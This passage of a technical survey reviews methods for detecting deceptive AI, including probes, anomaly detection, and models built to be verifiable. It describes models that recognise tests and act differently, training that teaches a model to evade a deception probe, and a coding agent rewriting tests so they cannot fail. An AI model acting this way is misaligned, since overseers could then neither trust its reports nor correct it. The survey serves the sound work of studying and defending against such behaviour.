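Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about one in 100. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

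A second monitor can help, but how independent its mistakes are from the probe's can matter more than a slightly better score. If it has the same error rates as the probe and its mistakes are unrelated, using it to check the 10,098 alarms leaves about 98 real ones and 100 false ones. If it flags the same honest responses as the probe, it removes hardly any false alarms.

### Why labelled deception is scarce

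To count the deceptive responses a probe misses, a tester has to know which responses are deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

One difficulty is distinguishing strategic deception from reflex. A stick insect deceives birds without intending to, and a model that has learned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may also be responding by reflex. To tell the difference, researchers have to change the information the model has about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

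Role-play is another source of doubt about whether a model is being deceptive. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that all was well, but it included stage directions describing the agent's rigid posture. It seems to have treated the prompt as a request for fiction, in which case it was not trying to deceive anyone.

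A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini say otherwise. Gemini may have been sincere when it falsely claimed to be Qwen.

Hollinsworth and colleagues try to avoid these problems by looking for statements the model believes to be false, regardless of its intentions. This makes labelling easier, but the probe may miss an agent that deceives by leaving things out. *AgentDecept* (2026) therefore trains separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation. It also cites warnings against treating a probe's score as direct access to a model's beliefs.

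Even the narrower target depends on knowing what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test cases only from lies that some existing method can expose, and those may be the easy ones to detect. Labeling mistakes add further error. When Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check one published data set, its answers conflicted with 34% of the labels on supposed lies.

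### Models that recognise tests or train against the probe

Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written various prompts. It often guessed an AI safety researcher for MASK prompts, but rarely for prompts from real applications. A model that can tell the difference may behave differently in tests. The bound from 300 test cases then applies only to its behaviour in tests, and adding more cases of the same kind doesn't change that. Google DeepMind's team suggests suppressing this awareness by adding a suitable vector to the activations during tests. This is another way to get realistic behaviour, but it has its own weaknesses.

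A score also applies only to the model as it was when tested. If developers then train the model to keep the probe's score low, it can succeed by becoming honest or by deceiving in a way the probe doesn't detect, and the score would be low in both cases. Google DeepMind's team expects that enough training pressure will break any method that uses a model's internals to guide training. None of the tests above measured how well a probe detects deception after such training.

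### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano proposed in 2022, is a more principled approach that would not need examples of deception. It starts from outputs that people trust and flags any new output that the model produced for different reasons. For example, a coding agent usually reports that all the tests pass because it ran them and they passed. If it made the same report after rewriting the tests so that they could not fail, the detector would flag it.

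In its 2026 overview, the Alignment Research Center writes that a working version of this idea would fix both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by gaming its grading. But nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The overview's writer "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work, and the Center has mostly set the idea aside while it tries to explain why models perform well. Every new input changes the computation a little, so a definition has to specify which changes count as a different reason for the model's output. Without that definition, researchers can't prove that a detector is sound, or even say exactly what soundness would mean.

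Cheap versions replace "different reasons" with "unusual activations". *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes a simple one, which fits a Gaussian with average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to features of trusted examples. The anomaly score of a new example with features $x$ is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the average, relative to how the features normally vary together. Suppose two features have average 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The point (1, 1) has a distance of about 1.0, but (1, −1) has a distance of about 4.5, because two features that normally rise and fall together have moved in opposite directions.

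Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many such detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. They fitted the detectors on easy questions with names from Alice's group, then tested whether the detectors could distinguish the two kinds of answer on hard questions with new names. The table gives the average AUROC over all detectors for four of the tasks.

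| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked for every model and task. On the sentiment task, average performance was close to chance even though both models had learned the shortcut. An earlier version of the test used only two names. Most tasks became harder when the researchers added more names, so some of the earlier success probably came from recognising "Alice".

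Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) get closer to the original idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They make many small changes to the weights, using the same kind of sampler that estimates the local learning coefficient, and watch how the loss on each example responds. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, the changes should affect them in similar ways. The score for a test input $x$ is its average correlation with $n$ trusted examples $z_i$:

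$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_{w}\left(\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat y; w)\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $w$ ranges over the altered weights, and $\hat y$ is the model's original answer. A low score indicates an anomaly. The AUROC was at least 0.98 for each kind of backdoor planted in the language models, even where an attacker had disguised the activations to defeat other detectors.

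Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for this success. A hidden mechanism has to leave normal behaviour unchanged, so it should depend on directions in weight space that hardly affect the model's behaviour on the trusted examples. This is plausible for a backdoor added to a finished model. It is less clear for a model that deceives with the same planning and writing skills it uses in honest work, because deception and honest work would then share much of the same mechanism. The method also flags unfamiliar but harmless images, so a flag alone is not evidence of deception.

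### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in 2025 that looking inside models might let developers block all attempts to trick the models into misbehaving, instead of discovering each trick by experience. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). He had once believed that studying internals was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but came to think that studying neither internals nor behaviour can provide them for superintelligent systems. The tools for reading activations make errors, and when researchers find no deception in a network, they could still have missed it.

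Nanda still expects interpretability to help, because its mistakes differ from those of monitors that read text. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda praised probes as a "really boring technique" that works. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda explained that the team has since moved from reverse-engineering whole models to methods it can test on practical tasks. Nanda's team aims to gather evidence about particular incidents, such as whether a model that introduced a security flaw was scheming or confused, rather than prove that a model is safe.

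In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work. Gao argues that researchers are finding ever simpler and more faithful circuits, and expects full understanding to make it much easier to work out what a model is really doing. A full explanation could also rule out deception through mechanisms nobody thought to test, which no probe can do.

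The disagreement is largely about how complete an explanation has to be. One commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and so exclude any deception in the rest. Nanda replied that today's explanations are too loose for this, because the part researchers think they understand can carry information nobody has accounted for. Another commenter noted that no explanation so far had accounted for more than roughly 20% to 50% of even the tiny piece of a model it was meant to explain.

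## Classifiers trained or built to be easy to verify

Most of the methods so far try to check a finished network. A developer can also make the network easier to check, either by training weights that make proofs easy or by building the model in a form that allows exact answers. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained the same classifier design in two ways on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained the first version to resist attacks that change each colour value by up to 2/255. It classified 72% of the test images correctly under a strong set of attacks, but alpha-beta-CROWN could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. They trained the second version with a loss based on proved bounds, and the verifier proved robustness for 65% of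 the test images.

### A loss computed from bounds

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the margins $m_j$ by which the correct label's score exceeds the score of each other label $j$. Certified training replaces each margin with a lower bound $\underline{m}_j$ that holds for every input in the box around the training image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cert}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j} e^{-\underline{m}_j}\Big)$$

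This loss is at least as large as the ordinary loss on any input in the box. If it falls below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, every bound must be positive, which proves that the network is robust at that image.

Suppose a network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons that both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2)$, which is simply $x+2$ on this range. There are two labels, and the margin is

$$m = 2h_1 - h_2 - 0.5 = x + 1.5$$

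The smallest true margin is 0.5, so the network is robust. Interval bounds treat the two neurons as independent values between 1 and 3, although they are always equal. The lower bound on the margin is therefore $2 - 3 - 0.5 = -1.5$, and the certified loss is 1.70. If the output weights were 1 and 0 instead of 2 and −1, the function would be the same, but the bound would be 0.5 and the certified loss 0.47. The ordinary loss at $x = 0$ is 0.20 in both cases, so ordinary training doesn't favour either set of weights.

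Gradient descent on the certified loss adjusts the weights to raise the bound. Raising the weight of −1 by 0.1 raises the bound by 0.3, because that weight multiplies the top of its neuron's range. Raising the weight of 2 by the same amount raises the bound by 0.1. Training therefore shrinks the negative weight three times as fast as it increases the positive one, until the two neurons no longer push the output in opposite directions.

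Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, analyse this effect for networks of linear layers. With two layers, the true output range and the interval bound extend on each side of the centre by

$$\left|W^{(2)}W^{(1)}\right|\epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left|W^{(2)}\right|\left|W^{(1)}\right|\epsilon$$

where the bars make every entry positive. They measure tightness as the ratio of the first to the second, which is 1/3 for the first set of weights above. The ratio is 1 only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. This is a severe restriction. If the two layers together form a 100-by-100 matrix with no zeros in the weights, a developer can choose only 199 of its 10,000 signs freely. Mao and colleagues conclude that interval training makes networks provable by taking away much of their flexibility,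 which also makes them less accurate.

The best current methods therefore apply less of this pressure. SABR uses an attack to find a bad input and computes interval bounds only for a small box around it. MTL-IBP adds the certified loss, with a small weight, to the loss on inputs found by an attack. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, also combines the two, but its attack part trains the network to match the output probabilities of an adversarially trained "teacher". These losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst case, but this doesn't weaken the final guarantee because a sound verifier checks each image after training.

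For a small network at a perturbation radius of 2/255, Mao and colleagues measured an interval-bound tightness of 0.001 after adversarial training, 0.18 after SABR and 0.80 after pure interval training. SABR reached a certified accuracy of 57.7%, compared with 51.3% for interval training. Two methods that use interval bounds only weakly or not at all reached 62.0% and 60.7%, with tightness below 0.04. A network can therefore be provably robust without nearly exact interval bounds.

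### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy counts only the correctly classified images for which a verifier also proves robustness. The table combines results from Melis and colleagues with results from Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, who retuned several older methods in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). The figure for ordinary networks comes from *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021). SortNet and CC-DIST are two other certified training methods. SortNet uses a design in which no output can change by more than the largest change to any input, and CC-DIST also learns from a teacher.

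| Network | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary networks | above 95% | not reported | above 95% | not reported |
| Adversarially trained | 88.7% | about 0% | 73.6% | about 0% |
| Interval training, retuned | 71.4% | 55.5% | 52.6% | 35.1% |
| SABR, retuned | 82.0% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 35.0% |
| CC-DIST | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
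| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

A network certified for perturbations of up to 2/255 makes three or four times as many mistakes on unaltered images as a good ordinary network. One certified for perturbations of up to 8/255 misclassifies nearly half of the unaltered images.

Better verifiers would hardly improve these figures, because certified accuracy is limited by how many images these networks classify robustly. At 2/255, attacks failed on 68.4% of test images for AD-CERT, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 65.1% robust, so only about 3% are undecided. At 8/255, fewer than 1% are undecided.

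Progress at the larger radius has nearly stopped. Interval training dates from 2018, yet with good settings it comes within one percentage point of AD-CERT's certified accuracy. *CTBENCH* (2024) had already found that much of the reported advantage of newer methods disappears when researchers tune the older ones equally well. Kaulen and colleagues point out that researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the test images. Their own results were worse when they chose settings on separate images, so the table somewhat overstates how well these networks would do on new photographs.

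Checking the MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues selected at a perturbation radius of 2/255 took 1,311 hours of computing with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours without changing which networks offered the best trade-offs.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

CROWN's linear bounds are usually much tighter than intervals, but tighter relaxations mostly gave worse results in training when Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five relaxations in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They rated a relaxation as tighter if it certified more images, over a range of radii, on the same ordinarily trained network. They then used each relaxation both to train a network and to certify it, with a radius of 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

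| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified, MNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox (intervals for undecided ReLUs only) | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN, with interval bounds for hidden layers | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ (two parallel lines around each ReLU) | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the tighter one certifies at least as many images when each has its best possible weights. hBox is strictly tighter than intervals but still did worse, so gradient descent must have failed to find good weights for it.

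One obstacle is that bounds can be discontinuous in the network's weights. For example, the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1$ has a true minimum of 1 when $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and $w$ is a weight near 0. CROWN chooses the lower line for the ReLU according to which side of zero contains more of the ReLU's input range. For $w = 0$ it uses the flat line and gets the exact bound of 1. For $w = 0.01$ it switches to the sloped line, and the bound drops to 0.01. The gradient just before the switch does not reflect this drop. Interval bounds give 1 on both sides of the switch.

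The other obstacle is how sensitive the bounds are to the network's weights. With intervals, each bound is piecewise linear in the first layer's weights. With CROWN or DeepZ, it can be a ratio of polynomials whose degree multiplies with every layer. For three layers of weights with 100 neurons each, the degree can reach 60,000. Such functions can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck.

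Jovanović and colleagues could not measure how much each obstacle contributes. When they modified the relaxations to remove one obstacle, something else usually got worse, and none of the modified versions beat intervals. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), smoothing the loss made tight relaxations usable in training, which supports their explanation. Mixed methods such as CROWN-IBP, which starts with CROWN bounds and moves towards intervals during training, also help. In Kaulen and colleagues' retuned experiments at 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 76.8% standard and 59.9% certified accuracy, well above interval training on both.

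Mao and colleagues report that interval training tightens a network's interval bounds, while training methods that don't use intervals barely change them. A relaxation's tightness on an ordinary network is therefore a poor guide to its tightness on a network trained to be easy to verify.

### Networks that exist but are hard to find

In principle, a network can be verifiable by interval analysis without losing accuracy. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proved this for ReLU networks, and *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the proof to most common activation functions. For any continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded domain and any error $\delta > 0$, there is a network whose interval bounds, for every box of inputs in the domain, lie within $\delta$ of the true minimum and maximum of $f$ over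 that box. So if a robust way of classifying photographs exists, some network implements it and has interval bounds tight enough to prove that it is robust.

The proof builds the network as a sum of many small step-like pieces, and the number of pieces grows exponentially. If a construction needed one piece for every cell of a grid with ten divisions per input, a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values would require $10^{3072}$ pieces.

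Wang and colleagues also proved that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can turn every network into one with nearly exact interval bounds. If one existed, a single interval pass through the new network would closely approximate the range of the original's outputs. For outputs between 0 and 1, answering 1/2 for both ends of the range is always correct to within 1/2, but guaranteeing any smaller error is harder than every NP-complete problem, unless coNP is contained in NP. This is a worst-case result, so a fast algorithm may still exist for the functions that matter in practice.

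Near-exact bounds can also be too loose to prove robustness. Mirman and colleagues consider three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with alternating labels. A robust classifier should give the right label at every distance below 1 from each point, and simple networks do this. But interval analysis cannot prove this for all those distances on any ReLU network, whatever its size or shape. This is consistent with the approximation theorem because a suitable network exists for any fixed distance below 1. However, the score approaches zero near the midpoint between two labels, so any fixed error in the bounds eventually becomes too large.

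For networks with one hidden layer, the limit holds even when there is space between the regions. If nine points with alternating labels are spaced 2 apart, each surrounded by a region of radius 1/2, interval analysis cannot prove that any such network, however wide, classifies every region correctly.

Tighter relaxations also have limits. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, found that tighter relaxations can exactly analyse a wider range of functions of one input. But for some simple convex functions of several inputs, even the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately can't give an exact analysis, whatever network represents the function. According to *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024), treating several neurons together doesn't remove this limit by itself,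 but it does allow exact answers if someone first adds a polynomial number of well-chosen neurons to the network or splits the input domain into parts.

Training follows a gradient within a fixed, fairly small architecture instead of building the network piece by piece, as the existence proofs do. Making the architecture bigger has helped only a little. Doubling the width of a seven-layer network raised SABR's certified accuracy at 2/255 from 62.8% to 63.3%, and with interval training, adding layers beyond the seventh lowered certified accuracy even on the training images. The approximation theorem rules out the explanation that no accurate and provable network exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to close the accuracy gap.

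### Models whose form makes explanation tractable

Developers can also avoid large networks and use a model that a program can analyse exactly. They usually want to find a sufficient reason, a set of input features whose values fix the model's answer whatever the other features are. For example, a bank could prove that, given an applicant's income and debt, the model would have rejected the application whatever the other entries were.

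A proposed reason for a decision tree's answer is easy to check. A program tests whether every leaf compatible with the fixed features gives the same answer.

An additive model gives each feature its own function and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

An additive classifier gives each feature a separate score and answers "yes" if the scores sum to at least 0. Since the features don't interact, a program can find the worst value of each one separately. Suppose the sum is 3, and changing the five features could lower it by at most 0.5, 1, 1.2, 2 and 4. The first three together can lower it by only 2.7, so fixing the last two guarantees a "yes". Fixing any single feature would not. Letting features vary in order of their possible effect, smallest first, for as long as the answer is guaranteed always leaves the smallest sufficient reason, meaning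 the smallest set of fixed features that guarantees the answer. A program that used an arbitrary order could release the feature worth 2, then the one worth 0.5, and be unable to release any of the remaining three.

In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) worked out how hard such questions are to answer for different additive models. The table combines their results with those of Barceló and colleagues for trees, linear models and ordinary networks. "Fast" means a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

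| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Additive model, few values per feature | Neural additive model, continuous features | Ordinary ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features fix the answer? | fast | fast | fast | coNP-hard | coNP-complete |
| How few features must change to flip it? | fast | fast | fast | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | fast | fast | coNP-hard | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
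| How many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

If each feature of an additive model can take only a few values, a program can find the worst one by trying them all. If the features are continuous and the function for each is a neural network, finding the worst value is itself a verification problem. If the functions are cubic splines, which are made of simple polynomial pieces, the worst value can be found with calculus, and the first three questions can again be answered quickly. Counting remains hard for additive models because the possible contributions can combine in exponentially many ways. It becomes manageable if each feature has few possible values and the model's coefficients have few digits.

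Combining models that are easy to verify often produces one that is hard to verify. Practitioners rarely rely on a single tree, because averaging or adding up many trees, as random forests and XGBoost do, usually gives better predictions. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that all four questions become as hard for tree ensembles as for neural networks, even if every tree has a small fixed size. Combining just two linear models is enough to make the questions hard. The questions are easier to answer for an ensemble with few trees. Three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations of leaves, which a computer can check, but 100 such trees have up to $10^{200}$.

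### Run times for neural additive models

A neural additive model uses a small network for each feature. Exact verification is hard in theory but much easier in practice, because each network has only one input. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses alpha-beta-CROWN to bound each feature's worst effect tightly enough to rank the features. A binary search then finds how many features must be held fixed to guarantee the prediction, which takes about five verifier queries for 30 features. The guarantee holds as long as the other features stay within a set distance of their original values.

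The table gives the average number of features per explanation and the average time to find one. The older method tries to release one feature at a time, starting with those that seem to matter least, and doesn't guarantee the smallest explanation.

| Data | New method | Older method | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.3 features, 637 s | not reported |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 3.8 features, 408 s | 2.7 features, 5 s |
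| FICO HELOC, home loans | 5.6 features, 318 s | 9.5 features, 250 s | 3.0 features, 7 s |

The new method was slower on the home loan data, but its explanations were much smaller. Sampling, which replaced each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced test values, was far faster and gave shorter explanations, but the verifier confirmed only 31% of them on the credit data and 25% on the home loan data. People usually interpret these models by looking at sampled curves, which can miss a narrow dip where one feature would reverse the decision.

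### How the cost depends on the task

On handwritten digits, certified training reduces accuracy very little. In Melis and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained network classified 99.5% of digits correctly, compared with 99.3% for a certified network of the same design. The verifier proved 98.5% of digits robust when every pixel could change by up to a tenth of its full range. At three tenths, the certified network's accuracy was 98.9%, and the verifier proved 94.0% robust. These pixel changes are much larger than the ones used for photographs, but a digit is mostly black and white, so a network can probably ignore moderate changes in brightness without losing much information.

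TinyImageNet has 200 object classes and is hard for small networks however they are trained. At a perturbation radius of 1/255, adversarial training reached 46.8% standard accuracy, while AD-CERT reached 40.1% standard and 28.2% certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues retuned the older MTL-IBP and reached 30.7% certified accuracy, with almost the same standard accuracy as AD-CERT. These comparisons use networks of the same size, so they leave out the further advantage of much larger ordinary networks that no verifier can handle.

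For tables of data such as loan applications, using an additive model may sacrifice little accuracy. Bassan and colleagues describe the accuracy of neural additive models on such data as competitive, though their experiments measure explanations rather than predictions. These models can't represent interactions between features. To compute the XOR of two bits, for example, a model would have to give (0, 1) and (1, 0) scores of at least 0, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) scores below 0. This is impossible in an additive model because the two pairs of scores have the same total. In a photograph, the significance of a pixel depends on the pixels around it, so an additive model of separate pixels would be easy to explain but nearly useless for recognising objects.

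## Transformers built so that their circuits can be checked

An additive model can't write text, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. Two recent projects modified the transformer to make its circuits easier to inspect. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models at OpenAI in which nearly every weight is zero, so that a person can read the few connections behind a behaviour. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, replaced the parts of a transformer that solvers handle badly, then proved four properties of one circuit.

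### Training with almost every weight at zero

Gao and colleagues trained small models, similar in design to GPT-2, on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, and usually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

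In a dense network, each neuron connects to thousands of others and usually responds to many unrelated things. When connections are scarce, spreading a concept over many neurons takes too many connections, so training tends to represent each concept with only a few neurons. Gao and colleagues also added one dense part, a table of how strongly each token predicts the next. The table is easy to read, and with it the sparse layers don't have to learn these simple statistics.

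To find circuits, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double closing quote. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, single attention channels, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream, the list of numbers through which the layers communicate. Each node $i$ gets a switch $\sigma(\tau_i)$, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes. Gradient descent then adjusts the $\tau_i$ to minimise

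$$\text{task loss} + k\sum_i \sigma(\tau_i)$$

where $k$ sets the penalty for each node. A switch has no useful gradient, so the program uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place. A removed node stays fixed at its average over the training text. The target loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in the dense model when the two models had equal loss on ordinary code. Removing only a task's circuit from the sparse model ruined the model's performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

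### Two circuits a person can read

The quote circuit has 12 nodes and uses 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. The first MLP produces two signals. One is positive for any opening quote, and the other is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string.

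A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If this account is right, a long nested list should cause errors by diluting the average. Such lists did cause errors, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence than a small circuit alone. But Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits by hand for only three of the 20 tasks, which they chose because they seemed simple, and each took about a day.

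Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how much of a sparse model can be understood without first choosing a task. They removed one MLP weight at a time, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. In the model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the nonzero weights reliably passed on new text. In the fairest comparison, between two models of the same design trained on the same stories, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparsity helped, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short rule that passed.

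### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights don't form. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks but only about 60 trillion otherwise. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised chips would need extra space for the irregular wiring, so sparse models can't fully match the efficiency of dense ones.

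They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists both problems. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to train new models a downside that the team accepts in order to get clean circuits. The team hopes to build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3 and learn from them what to look for in larger ones.

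Bridges connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. Before each attention block and each MLP, one small map translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates back. Training penalizes both inaccurate translations and changes in the dense model's predictions when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other. When Gao and colleagues changed the quote-type signal in a sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect.

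The bridge results are preliminary. They show that the translated direction can steer the dense model, but a direction can steer a model that doesn't normally use it, as the carry experiment on Llama suggested.

### When pruning finds a circuit the model doesn't use

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But pruning also found circuits for a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing the right pronoun. Since the model had no reason to learn the nonsense task, pruning must have assembled that circuit from parts with other uses.

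Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The pruning examples always paired people of different genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced a circuit that gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the same sentences.

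The final normalisation step can make a pruned circuit look better than it is, because it rescales the activations to a standard size. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 to the evidence for the right word, in a vector of length 100. Dividing by the length gives 0.1. If a circuit keeps only one of these nodes and its vector has length 5, the result is 0.2, so a tenth of the evidence looks twice as strong. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger.

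Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The results are evidence against the pruning method, but sparse training could still be sound. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. A commenter on Drori's post suggested letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to remove. Hadad and colleagues' verifier does something similar for small image classifiers.

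### Parts that a solver can handle

A solver like the one in *Reluplex* needs formulas made of linear pieces. Ordinary transformers contain several operations that don't have this form, and Somani found a substitute for each.

| Part | The obstacle | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, which turns relevance scores into attention weights | Exponentials and a division | Sparsemax |
| GELU, the activation function in GPT-2's MLPs | A smooth curve with no linear pieces | LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant |
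| Layer normalisation | Division by the standard deviation of the activations, which needs a square root | Division by a constant, which can be merged into the weights |
| Relevance scores | Products of two varying activations | A fixed program that chooses where to attend |

Sparsemax picks the nonnegative attention weights that add up to 1 and are closest to the scores. For scores of 1, 0.6 and −1, softmax gives weights of about 0.55, 0.37 and 0.08. For the same scores, sparsemax subtracts 0.3 from each and replaces negative results with zero, which gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The weights are a linear function of the scores as long as the same tokens keep nonzero weights. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) had already used sparsemax to formulate exact robustness checks for transformers. Wei, Wu and colleagues instead kept softmax and derived tighter bounds on it.

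Somani trained models the size of GPT-2 Small with these substitutes and measured their loss on web text. The last row follows from the perplexity Somani reports, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss.

| Model | Loss | Increase over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, trained the same way | 3.134 | |
| With sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.197 | 0.063 |
| Same model after removal of layer normalisation | 3.206 | 0.072 |
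| Same model with attention programs installed | 3.241 | 0.107 |

Removing layer normalisation raised the loss by 0.0087 over the model's starting point, after 5,000 further training steps. This figure excludes the increase caused by sparsemax. Compared with the GPT-2 baseline, the loss is 0.0716 higher, which raises perplexity by about 7%. The model in the final proof also contains the programs, and its perplexity is about 11% above the baseline.

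### Four properties of a circuit

Somani's specification has four parts, all limited to a stated list of prompts and a choice between two tokens:

- **Equivalence:** on every prompt, the circuit makes the same choice as a simple written rule.
- **Invariance:** changes that should be irrelevant, such as different text inside the quotes, don't alter the choice.
- **Edge necessity:** for each connection, setting it to zero changes the choice on at least one prompt.
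- **Robustness:** the choice stays the same if every number in the circuit's final vector changes by up to $\epsilon$.

Robustness has an exact formula once layer normalisation is gone. Let $m$ be the margin between the two tokens' scores, and let $u$ and $v$ be the weights that turn the final vector into the scores for the right and wrong token. The choice is safe exactly when

$$m > \epsilon\sum_i |u_i - v_i|$$

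If the weight differences add up to 200 and the margin is 3, for example, every number can move by just under 0.015.

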